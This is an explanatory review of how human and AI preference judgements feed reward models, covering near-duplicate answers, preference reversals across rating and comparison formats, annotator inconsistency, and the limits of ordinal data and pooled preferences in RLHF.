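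These results favour selecting pairs over taking whichever come first. However, the language-model tests involved no new human annotators and didn't compare the method with other ways of selecting pairs, such as disagreement among reward models. The theory also assumes that the pool for each prompt contains answers that differ in the relevant ways. If all the answers are nearly identical, labelling more of them won't teach the model those differences, a problem Zhang and colleagues found in practice.

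### One example for each group

When there are too many outputs for anyone to read, software can group similar ones and show one prototype from each group. The groupwise interface that Kompatscher and colleagues built for robot clips groups them in a way that could support this. It first aligns the clips in time, so that the same movement counts as similar at different speeds. It then merges the most similar clips into small groups, and the most similar groups into larger ones, until all the clips belong to a single tree. The top of the tree gives a few broad groups, and lower levels give many narrow ones.

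Kompatscher and colleagues also tried two methods that plot each clip as a point on a flat map. Users would have had to draw around each group by hand, and one method often failed to place similar clips together. The tree already groups clips at several levels of detail.

The developer still has to decide which member should represent each group. Choosing the most typical member can hide uncommon flaws. Suppose a group contains 25 messages to the landlord, five of which cite an invented law. The most typical message probably doesn't cite one. A prototype drawn at random has a 20% chance of citing one. An annotator who reads two random messages from the group has a 37% chance of seeing at least one invented law, and reading five raises the chance to 71%. But each extra message uses up some of the time that prototypes were meant to save.

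Approving a sound prototype gives the five bad messages the same credit, and rejecting a flawed one counts against the 20 good messages. Asking more annotators about the same prototype won't correct either mistake.

How often this happens depends on how the software measures similarity. Two letters can be identical except that one mentions a real law and the other an invented one, and a measure based on wording will probably group them together. A developer can check for such problems by asking annotators to judge a few other members of each group. If the annotators judge these differently from the prototype, the developer can move down the tree and use narrower groups.

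### When near-duplicates change the reward

Leaving several similar answers in the data can also distort the rewards inferred with the Luce choice rule when people pick from a larger set. Splitting the judgements into pairs doesn't always prevent this. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that a single duplicate can change which answer gets the highest reward, even with unlimited pairwise comparisons.

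Their example has three groups of annotators with conflicting tastes, making up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population. If we apply it to the landlord drafts, 64% of people prefer the friendly draft to the firm one, 64% prefer the firm draft to the detailed one, and 55% prefer the detailed draft to the friendly one. The developer collects the same number of comparisons for every pair and fits the Bradley-Terry model with a small penalty on large rewards. The drafts' rewards are then in the same order as their average win rates, counting each draft as winning half the time against itself.

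| Draft | Average win rate with three drafts | Average win rate after adding a copy of the detailed draft |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 53% | 51% |
| Firm | 50% | 53% |
| Detailed | 47% | 48% |

The copy adds one pairing that the firm draft usually wins and another that the friendly draft usually loses. The firm draft moves into first place, although nobody has changed their mind about any pair. This can happen because the majority preferences form a circle. No single set of rewards fits a circle, so the order depends on how often each draft appears in the comparisons.

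Developers can fix exact copies by combining their data. For near-copies, Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others. They represent each answer as a point in a space of features, such as the numerical summary that a language model makes of a text. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Training then multiplies the usual penalty for each comparison by the weights of the two answers:

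weighted penalty = weight of A × weight of B × usual penalty

If the three original drafts have weights of 1/3 each, the detailed draft and its copy split one of those weights and get 1/6 each. With these weights, the average win rates return to 53%, 50% and 47%, and the friendly draft is first again. Procaccia and colleagues prove that their method keeps the rewards stable when someone adds a near-copy, if people value answers with similar features similarly.

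They illustrated the problem with descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator with different interests. They trained reward models on 1,000 comparisons, then on another 1,000 from a pool that also included descriptions of restaurants, which are similar to the food ones. With ordinary training, the topic with the highest reward changed from romance to art, but with the weights, the average reward for each topic stayed about the same.

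Procaccia and colleagues designed this case to show the effect, and they make no claim about how common near-duplicates are in real data. Zhang and colleagues' findings suggest that similar answers are common, but don't show how often they change which answer ranks first. Writing varied answers from the start should reduce the problem.

The weighting method may give a large weight to an answer that is unlike all the others, even if it is nonsense that no good policy would write. It also relies on the software's measure of similarity, as prototypes do. If two letters differ only in whether the law they cite exists, the software may treat them as near-copies and reduce the weight of the comparison that shows people prefer the real law.

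## Do people give the same answer when the format changes?

People often answer differently when the format changes, even when the options stay the same. Psychologists first saw this in the late 1960s with bets, and later with dictionaries and cameras. In the main test on chatbot answers, ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59% of pairs. But most of those disagreements involved a tie, and people also contradict themselves and each other when the format stays the same.

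### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, asked students to choose between two bets and later to put a price on each bet separately. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The average payoffs are almost the same, $3.95 for the safer bet and $3.94 for the riskier one.

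Many students chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first of three experiments, 127 of 173 students priced the riskier bet higher every time they chose the safer one. Random mistakes would have produced reversals in both directions, but choosing the riskier bet and pricing the safer one higher was much rarer.

Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually not far enough. When choosing between two bets, people have no such starting point, so the chance of winning counts for more, which would explain the pattern.

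The effect has held up well. Lichtenstein and Slovic found it again among casino patrons in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*). In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment with stricter controls, expecting the reversals to disappear, but still found them.

These experiments are weaker evidence about chatbot ratings than they may seem, because they asked people for prices rather than ratings. Slovic and Lichtenstein had earlier found that when people rated how attractive a bet was, the chance of winning mattered most, just as it did when they chose between bets. So asking for a number isn't enough to cause a reversal, and it also matters what the number stands for.

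### Judged together or alone

In 1996, the psychologist Christopher Hsee ran a study that more closely parallels rating and comparing. He asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary, using one with 10,000 entries that looked new and another with 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

| What each person saw | Price for 10,000 entries, like new | Price for 20,000 entries, torn cover |
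|---|---|---|
| One dictionary | $24 | $20 |
| Both dictionaries | $19 | $27 |

Both groups named prices, so the response scale can't explain the reversal. Hsee argues that it happens because some qualities are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. When people see both dictionaries, they can easily compare the number of entries, so they give it more weight. When Andrew Vonasch and colleagues repeated a related set of Hsee's experiments in 2023, most of the results held.

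An annotator who rates a tenant's message to the landlord on its own may notice its tone but not that it sets no deadline for the repair. The omission is obvious next to a message that sets one. Comparisons are therefore better when the difference matters to the tenant. But they can also draw attention to a small difference in wording that the tenant, who will receive only one message, would never have noticed.

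### How a third option changes a choice between two

Under the Luce choice rule, adding an option doesn't change the ratio between the chances of choosing the others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, describe three well-documented ways in which people break this rule:

- **Attraction effect:** A decoy, which is clearly worse than one of the options, makes that option more appealing.
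- **Compromise effect:** Extreme options make the one in the middle more appealing.
- **Similarity effect:** An option loses appeal when a similar one joins the set, as when two near-identical messages split their supporters.

They represent all three by letting an option's value depend on the set:

value of A in the set = value of A alone + effect of each other option + effect of each combination of other options

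The Luce rule uses only the first term. A decoy is a single other option that adds a positive effect, and a near-duplicate is one that adds a negative effect. The compromise effect needs the last term because an option is in the middle only when both extremes are present.

Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky showed in 1992 that adding an option can change how people choose between the existing ones. When they offered people $6 or an elegant pen, 36% took the pen. When they offered another group the same choice plus a less attractive pen, only 2% took the worse pen, but 46% took the elegant one. They also tested the compromise effect, the tendency to favor a middle option. People split evenly between a $170 camera and a $240 one, but when the choice included a $470 camera, 57% chose the $240 one and 22% chose the $170 one.

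In both examples, an existing option gained share when the set grew. Vote splitting among similar options can't cause this, because it can only reduce an existing option's share.

The attraction effect may arise because people count how many options each one beats on each quality. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) studies a rule of this kind, which gives an option credit for its full rank on each quality. For example, if annotators care equally about politeness and brevity, and Answer A is more polite but Answer B is shorter, each beats the other once. A decoy that is longer and less polite than A, but still more polite than B, breaks the tie. A now beats two options on politeness and one on brevity, while B beats two on brevity and none on politeness. A therefore leads three to two, although neither A nor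 B has changed.

The same rule can't produce the compromise effect. If one message is the most polite, another is the shortest and a third is in the middle on both, all three score two. A developer who corrected for decoys this way would still have to correct for the compromise effect separately.

The attraction effect is also less robust than early experiments suggested. In 2014, Shane Frederick and colleagues found that it mostly appeared when a table of numbers described the options, and tended to vanish when people saw pictures or experienced the options directly. That year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn found a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts. Chatbot answers are text, not tables of numbers, so experiments with products and prices don't show how much a decoy would sway an annotator.

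### Preferences made on the spot

One explanation for these results is that people often have no ready-made preference to report. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people construct many of their preferences when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. Changing the format brings different considerations to mind, so it can change the preference itself as well as how people express it.

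Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this idea to annotators. They distinguish between a preference that someone constructs from real considerations and a "non-attitude", an answer from someone with no opinion. They looked for both in the PRISM conversations, where some people scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model an 87 and then a 54.

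Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases where the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, including the scores for the greeting, and 14 as constructed preferences, including the scores for the reply about West. They chose these cases because the scores conflicted, so the proportions don't show how often annotators in general lack an opinion.

The Bradley-Terry model already allows for inconsistent answers. If someone picks A on 75% of occasions, the model treats this as a moderate preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, and they think annotators often have stable views when one answer is clearly better. They object to treating answers as preferences when the answers reflect no preference, or when they vary with features a system shouldn't learn, such as the wording of the question. More data averages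 out random variation, but it doesn't remove the effect of wording if every annotator sees the same wording.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold a preference once they have given it. Fifty people chose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. People noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer linking the name Lucifer to Venus and, after a swap, praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

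This weakens the case for treating an annotator's written explanation as a record of why they made a choice. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because people had just read two unfamiliar texts and may not have remembered which was which, and 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness.

### The main test on chatbot answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared the formats directly. They had Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot model, write five answers to each instruction. People rated single answers from 1 to 7 and independently compared pairs, which they could call equal. For 500 pairs, the researchers used the ratings to infer a preference for the answer with the higher score.

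| Ratings | Comparison | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Favour one answer | Favours the same answer | 27.3% |
| Tie | Tie | 13.3% |
| Tie | Favours one answer | 27.5% |
| Favour one answer | Tie | 17.5% |
| Favour one answer | Favours the other answer | 14.2% |

The formats agreed on 40.6% of pairs (the first two rows) and disagreed on the other 59.4%. In most of these disagreements (45% of all pairs), only one format gave a tie. The formats favoured opposite answers in only about 14% of pairs. When neither format gave a tie, both favoured the same answer about two-thirds of the time.

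Coarse ratings explain some of the ties. About 80% of answers scored above 4, and many got a perfect 7, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. This doesn't explain the 17.5% of pairs that got different ratings but tied in the comparison.

Agreement was still low. The two formats would have agreed on about 33% of pairs by chance, given how often each verdict occurred, and the actual figure was less than eight percentage points higher.

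But people also disagreed when the format stayed the same. Four people compared each pair, and Bansal and colleagues checked one person's verdict against the majority verdict of the other three, giving half credit when only one of the two verdicts was "equal". Agreement was 62.7%. Agreement between ratings and comparisons, scored the same way, was about 63%, so by this measure switching formats made no more difference than asking a different person.

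People sometimes change their answers even when the format stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. The rate was 74% when they had originally called that answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. In Bansal and colleagues' data, when the ratings favoured one answer, the comparison favoured the same one only 46% of the time. The lower rate suggests that changing the format or the annotator made some difference, though the two studies used different questions and answers.

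Because the researchers collected ratings and comparisons independently, the 59% reflects differences between people and occasions as well as the effect of format. In HelpSteer2-Preference, each annotator judged the same pair in both formats, so the two judgments were not independent. To isolate the effect of format, researchers would need to ask the same people again after a delay, in the same format for some pairs and in the other format for the rest.

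The disagreements were more common when the two answers were close in quality. Bansal and colleagues suggest that annotators then give more weight to one attribute, and that the format affects which one. In their summary, people rate dense answers higher but favour accuracy in comparisons. Yet in one of their examples, annotators preferred the denser answer in the comparison and marked it down in the ratings. The evidence that format changes what people attend to is therefore stronger than the evidence about the direction of the change.

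Close pairs can matter a great deal in training. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward differences, reward models trained on the data learned almost nothing. Reversing the 30% with the largest differences did far less damage. But Wu reversed every label in each group, which is more harmful than the mixture of ties and contradictions that a change of format produces.

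### Testing a model in the format that trained it

Bansal and colleagues also asked whether the format affects which trained system looks better. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using judgements from GPT-3.5-Turbo because they had too few from people. Alpaca-7B generated 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. People then evaluated the selected answers alongside those of a stronger OpenAI model, either by comparing them or by rating each answer alone.

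| Which reward model picked the answer | Gain in win rate when people compared | Gain in win rate when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Trained on comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

The gains are relative to an answer picked at random. In each format, the reward model trained on that format did better. The model trained on comparisons led by 5.9 points when people compared answers, while the model trained on ratings led by only 0.7 points when they rated them. The smaller lead is about four instructions out of 553 and could easily be chance.

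The pattern persisted when the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons before training, so the mathematical difference between learning from scores and learning from pairs is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A developer who both trains and tests with comparisons may measure an improvement that shrinks when users see one answer at a time.

### Stronger models and expert judges

No one seems to have directly replicated this test with people and stronger models. The data for a replication may already exist, since *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) includes 31,250 human judgements of open-ended answers, both as ratings from 1 to 5 and as comparisons.

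Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the closest recent experiment in *JudgmentBench*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, by instructing it to be more or less thorough, precise and clear. On some tasks, the 51 practising lawyers who judged the answers compared pairs, with no ties allowed. On others, they scored each answer against a detailed rubric written by legal experts.

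Lawyers favoured the answer meant to be better 66.9% of the time when comparing answers and 54.2% of the time when scoring them with a rubric, counting tied scores as half. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for a rubric score. The software assigned tasks and formats at random, so differences between lawyers are unlikely to explain the gap.

Length explains much of the advantage. The better answers were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues generated new versions of the worse answers that reversed which answer in each pair was longer, and had lawyers judge 300 of these pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the better answers' advantage above chance was associated with length. If this applied to the whole 16.9-point advantage, less than 6 points would remain. Preferring longer answers isn't necessarily bias, since a good legal analysis may need more words to deal with exceptions.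 Rubric scores may also depend partly on length.

No lawyer judged the same task both ways, so the experiment doesn't show how often an individual lawyer's verdict would change with the format. It also doesn't test a simple overall rating, because lawyers using the rubric scored many separate criteria. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so the rubrics may have left out the qualities that distinguished the answers.

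### Position, forced choices and fatigue

An option's position can affect whether people choose it, even when all the options are identical. In a 1977 experiment that Wu describes, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed people four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them gave position as a reason, but they described differences that didn't exist.

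Developers can shuffle the answers so that neither gets the better position more often. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), for example, 100 annotators compared AI answers with real posts in an order that changed at random from one item to the next. Even with shuffling, the position effect makes the gap between two answers' rewards look smaller than it is. Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and position favors the answer on the right by four to one, as in the stockings experiment. People would choose A 92% of the time when it is on the right and 40% when it is on the left. The average is 66% instead of the 73% that the rewards imply, so the developer would infer a gap of about 0.66. Four to one is probably an extreme case, since people comparing real answers have more than position to go on.

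Forced choice creates a similar problem because people with no preference still have to pick something. When people could say "equal" in Bansal and colleagues' comparisons, they did so for 31% of pairs. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, survey researchers have found that adding an "I don't know" option can dramatically change the distribution of answers.

Suppose 40% of annotators prefer A, 20% prefer B and 40% have no preference. The developer's treatment of the last group changes the reward:

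- If the developer allows ties and leaves them out of training, A wins 67% of the remaining comparisons and its reward is 0.69 higher.
- If the developer allows no ties and the undecided annotators guess, A wins 60% and its reward is 0.41 higher.
- If the developer allows no ties and the undecided annotators all pick the longer answer, B, then B wins 60% and its reward is 0.41 higher.

Leaving out ties makes the group of raters seem more decided than it is. If raters are forced to choose, the shortcut they use to break ties can outweigh their real preferences. A graded scale with "about the same" in the middle avoids both errors, provided training uses the ties and the strength of each preference.

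There is little direct evidence on how fatigue affects preference annotation. If tired annotators guess more, they weaken the signal. If 20% of answers were random guesses, a 73% preference would look like 68%. Tired annotators might instead rely more on shortcuts such as length, which would push the reward in one direction. Yang and colleagues note that comparisons may be fast partly because annotators use such shortcuts. Their software alternated between the two formats, so any fatigue should have affected both about equally.

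### Do AI judges depend on the format too?

Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't remove these problems. Bansal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo 42,000 pairs, and its ratings disagreed with its comparisons on 58% of them, about the same rate as for people. This result and those that follow are about models, and the causes may be different in people.

Forced choices can be unstable for models as well. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's scores for the two answers in a pair differed by an average of only 0.19 points on a 10-point scale. When it had to choose, it still picked winners, but its picks often changed when researchers repeated the question. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that irrelevant features sway AI judges' comparisons more easily than their scores. But all the AI judges that Yang and colleagues tested recovered the intended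 order of the legal answers better from comparisons than from rubric scores.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested whether a model's choice between two options depends on what else is in the list. They had Jev, a commercial model that gives each option a probability, classify texts such as messages from bank customers, so the experiment measured correct answers rather than preferences.

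Every kind of added option changed the odds between the correct answer and its strongest rival by more than the usual variation between runs. The typical change was between 0.20 and 0.52 in log-odds, the scale of Bradley-Terry rewards. A change of 0.52 would turn an even split into about 63% to 37%. With 255 options, the typical change was about 1, which would turn an even split into 73% to 27%.

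Rajput and colleagues found a similarity effect, in which an option similar to the wrong answer took probability mainly from that answer. They found no attraction effect. When they added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the correct answer's probability fell only from 66% to 64%. The Luce rule predicts a fall to about 49%, because it treats the paraphrase as a new competitor.

In a different model, which scored each option separately, the odds between the original two options barely changed. But adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer then lowered the correct answer's probability much more, roughly as the Luce rule predicts. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option also removed nearly all the effect of the list, but Jev picked the correct answer 8.7 percentage points less often.

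## Can choices show how much people care, and what happens when they disagree?

A comparison records which answer someone prefers, but not how strongly they prefer it. Economists call such data ordinal, and they call data that also measure the strength of a preference cardinal. Strength matters when training improves some answers at the expense of others, or when an answer pleases one group of people but disappoints another.

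### A spelling mistake and a medical error

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of two models that differ on three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous mistake in a medical answer, an improvement worth 100 points to the developer. Model B is better on the other two prompts, by 0.2 points each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is better overall by 99.6 points.

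The share of annotators who prefer an answer may not show how much they care about the difference. Suppose 99% prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and 99% prefer sound medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley-Terry model gives both improvements the same reward gap, about 4.6. The share also depends partly on how easy the difference is to see, so a subtle medical error could get a smaller gap than an obvious spelling mistake.

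### Why more comparisons may not help

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the model a developer would most prefer if it uses only ordinal data. The proof needs just two models and two prompts:

1. Model A gives the better answer to a medical question, and Model B gives the better answer to a request for proofreading.
2. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, but not on which prompt matters more. One runs a health service and prefers Model A. The other sells a proofreading tool and prefers Model B.
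3. Every comparison of two answers to the same prompt comes out the same for both developers, so their datasets are identical.
4. A method that sees only the dataset must choose the same model for both, and one of them gets the wrong model.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help, because the datasets remain identical. The proof treats the developer's preferences as the target, so it doesn't depend on people disagreeing. It assumes that these preferences are consistent, that annotators report them without error, and that the developer can't combine the best answers of both models. Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that training does involve trade-offs between answers. They tracked 100 test examples while training a model with direct preference optimisation, and 27% ended with a higher penalty than at the start.

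Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, reach a stronger conclusion from different assumptions. They treat a language model as a fixed set of strategies learned in initial training, plus a mechanism that selects a strategy for each prompt. Later training changes only how strategies are selected. Possible prompts far outnumber both the strategies and the model's internal representations of prompts, so the model can't always use the ideal strategy. They also assume the developer has unlimited, error-free comparisons of every pair of strategies on every prompt.

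Even then, for any such model and any training method, there are some values for which the trained model falls far short of the best one available. The ratio of the best model's average value to the trained model's grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. So the method may pick the wrong model, as in Whitfill and Slocum's proof, and also miss most of the value it could have gained.

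A small case based on one of their examples shows how this happens. Suppose a model must use the same strategy for three prompts:

| Strategy | Value on prompt 1 | Value on prompt 2 | Value on prompt 3 | Total value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |

Strategy C is nearly as good as the best strategy on every prompt, though it is never the best. RLHF selects A, which wins more comparisons but fails completely on the third prompt.

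Zhao and colleagues think that careful reasoning often resembles strategy C. A model that stops to check its work and change course gives longer answers, which look worse when the checking turns out to be unnecessary. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they paired two correct answers, one that changed course and one that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for an annotator, chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. But these pairs exclude cases where checking prevents a wrong answer, and comparisons would favour checking in those cases. The result also reflects an AI judge's preferences, which people may not share.

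### What mistakes can reveal

Both proofs assume that annotators never make mistakes, which removes a possible source of information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another. If people choose less consistently when two answers are close in value, their inconsistency shows how close the answers are. Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, a developer could learn how strong one person's preferences are by asking that person about every pair many times, and neither proof would apply.

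Whitfill and Slocum reply that real datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair. A reward model can pool information from similar pairs, but it then relies on the assumption that people's mistakes follow the formula.

Zhao and colleagues show how much depends on that assumption. Suppose the chance of choosing an answer is its value divided by the total value of the two answers. People would then choose an answer worth 2 over one worth 1 in 67% of cases, and an answer worth 200 over one worth 100 just as often. Developers couldn't tell from these comparisons that the second choice matters 100 times as much, and training could again go badly wrong. They also can't easily check which pattern people's mistakes follow.

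A little cardinal data, which measures how strong preferences are, could make a large difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking annotators to flag especially poor answers or state the size of some preferences. They cite a voting theory result in which the loss stays within a constant factor even though the number of numerical questions grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of options.

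### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask annotators for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The reward model then learns to make the difference between the two rewards match the stated sum:

penalty = (r(better answer) − r(worse answer) − stated sum)²

Before training, the researchers divide each annotator's sums by their standard deviation, so that someone who names large sums for everything doesn't dominate. They prove that with enough accurate sums, this method always finds the developer's preferred model. The proof assumes that value is linear in money, so $5 is always worth five times as much as $1.

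Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, provided more than 25,000 judgements of chatbot answers. They reported that naming a sum took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing. Some of the results are easy to understand, such as one annotator putting a high value on getting a proper answer about data structures instead of the error message "#NAME?", and a low value on getting a more formal definition of the nuclear family. But in a small test, annotators agreed with each other only about 67% of the time.

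The most direct experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the stated sums favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on comparisons. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, where the stated sums did much better (92% to 33%). The researchers had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded one that looked promising, so the result may overstate the advantage of using stated sums.

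In another experiment, a reward model simulated the annotator. Training on the exact differences between its scores raised the average reward 50% above that from training only on which answer scored higher. This shows how valuable accurate measures of preference strength would be, but the simulated annotator made no errors and used the same scale for every prompt. The remaining experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the real judgements. Except in the last row, the table shows the share of held-out pairs for which the trained model favoured the answer that annotators preferred.

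| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on stated sums |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated sum | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on stated sums did better on the pairs that annotators valued most, but no better on most pairs. It also scored 11 percentage points lower on style, which is a reasonable trade-off if substance matters more but would disappoint a tenant who mainly wants a polite letter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified which pairs differed in style or substance, so those two rows also depend on an AI judge.

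On Arena-Hard, the relative improvement is about 55%, but that is only two extra wins in every 100, and both models lost nearly every time. Whitfill and Slocum report no margin of error for these results. The benefit depended heavily on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the stated sums led 65% to 50% across all pairs, and with a stronger one, both methods scored 34%.

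Nobody actually paid for a better answer, but Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 meta-analysis to support their view that hypothetical and real payments don't differ greatly. If an annotator exaggerates every sum by the same proportion, dividing by the standard deviation removes the exaggeration. But if they exaggerate more for safety than for style, because caring about safety seems admirable, the exaggeration will distort the reward. People can also weigh different considerations when setting prices than when choosing, as Lichtenstein and Slovic found with bets. Annotators won't offer money to fix a medical error they don't notice.

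The researchers also argue that the stated sums contradict the Bradley-Terry model because they cluster more tightly than a logistic curve. This argument is weak because the logistic pattern in the model describes random variation in judgements of one pair, not differences in importance among thousands of pairs.

### "Slightly better" and "much better"

A graded comparison is an easier way to record the size of a preference. A developer might count "slightly better" as 1, "better" as 2 and "much better" as 3. In the example with three prompts, the medical improvement would get 3 and the two small ones 1 each, so the developer would correctly choose Model A. But if Model B had four small improvements, it would win four to three, even though their true value would total only 0.8 points. It would take 500 small improvements to equal the true value of the medical one.

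As with ratings, the steps on such a scale have no fixed size, which is why Whitfill and Slocum prefer money. But having a top grade limits the damage that a mistaken or exaggerated judgement can do.

The grades in HelpSteer2-Preference slightly improved a reward model's choices between answers to the same prompt, but that test doesn't show whether grades lead to good trade-offs between prompts.

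Zhao and colleagues suggest an even simpler scale, on which annotators call a tie unless one answer is significantly better. In the three-prompt example, only the medical improvement would count. They expect this to work only for a narrow set of tasks, such as those where an answer either succeeds or fails. The scale can't distinguish an important improvement from a vital one.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

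A developer who wants to serve many users also has to combine preferences from people who disagree. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 1 point and 40% prefer B by 10. If everyone chooses the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets a reward about 0.41 higher. But B is worth more on average, because averaged over everyone, choosing B over A gains 0.4 × 10 = 4 points from the minority and loses 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points from the majority.

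Random mistakes can correct this up to a point. If each person follows the Bradley-Terry formula with these gaps as rewards, someone who mildly prefers A chooses it 73% of the time, while someone who strongly prefers B almost never chooses A. A then wins only 44% of comparisons, and training favours B. If both gaps were three times as large, the majority would choose A 95% of the time, while the minority's choices would barely change because they were already almost all for B. A would again win most comparisons (57%), even though B's average advantage would have tripled.

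*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out. Most users benefit slightly, while the students who need the money may never hear about the grants.

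The students' income is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which means anything that affects people's judgements but that the reward model can't see. An annotator's identity, their mood and their reading of the instructions can all be hidden context. When a developer pools such judgements, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule:

Borda count of A = average share of people who prefer A, taken over the other answers

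If the developer compares all pairs equally often, the best-fitting rewards make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, so an answer with more wins gets a higher reward. One person can add to an answer's wins only by preferring it to more of the alternatives, and liking it ten times as much makes no difference if their choices stay the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people always choose what they prefer, no method can always recover the order of average values from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. The Borda order does match the order of average values when individual differences act like the same kind of random noise on every answer. The Pell Grants example doesn't fit this pattern, because the information matters far more to some people than to others. Training on numerical scores would recover the averages, but only if a point meant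 the same thing to everyone.

### How much value can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the result can get. In their model, each person values every answer somewhere between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by a number s. The larger s is, the more consistently people choose what they prefer. Gölz and colleagues then use a measure from voting theory called distortion:

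distortion = average value from the best allowed policy / average value from the trained policy

A distortion of 2 means that people could have got twice as much value. For each training method, the researchers look for the population that makes this ratio as large as possible, assuming unlimited comparisons in total. These are the limits they prove when there is no restriction on how far the policy can move from its starting model:

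| s | How often people choose an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Worst distortion with Nash learning | Distortion that RLHF can't exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

If each person gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a lower distortion than Nash learning. To see why, suppose s is 5 and a chatbot can give many answers, one of which is unusual. A minority of 20% values the unusual answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 80% value the unusual answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority chooses the unusual answer over any other 99% of the time and the majority does so 38% of the time, so overall people choose it almost exactly half the time.

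The ordinary answers also tie with each other, so every comparison splits evenly. No method can identify the unusual answer, even though its average value is 0.20 and the others' is 0.08. An answer picked at random will nearly always be an ordinary one, which gives people about 40% of the unusual one's value. Collecting several comparisons from each person might help a method recognise the minority, but Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF and Nash learning can do just as badly with that data.

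RLHF does worse when the policy has to stay near its starting model. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with s, and some ways of choosing pairs make it unbounded. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem in this analysis. If annotators almost always compare each of two answers with a third that the policy can hardly ever write, the rewards may predict those comparisons well and still rank the first two answers in the wrong order, which is the only order that matters for the policy's output.

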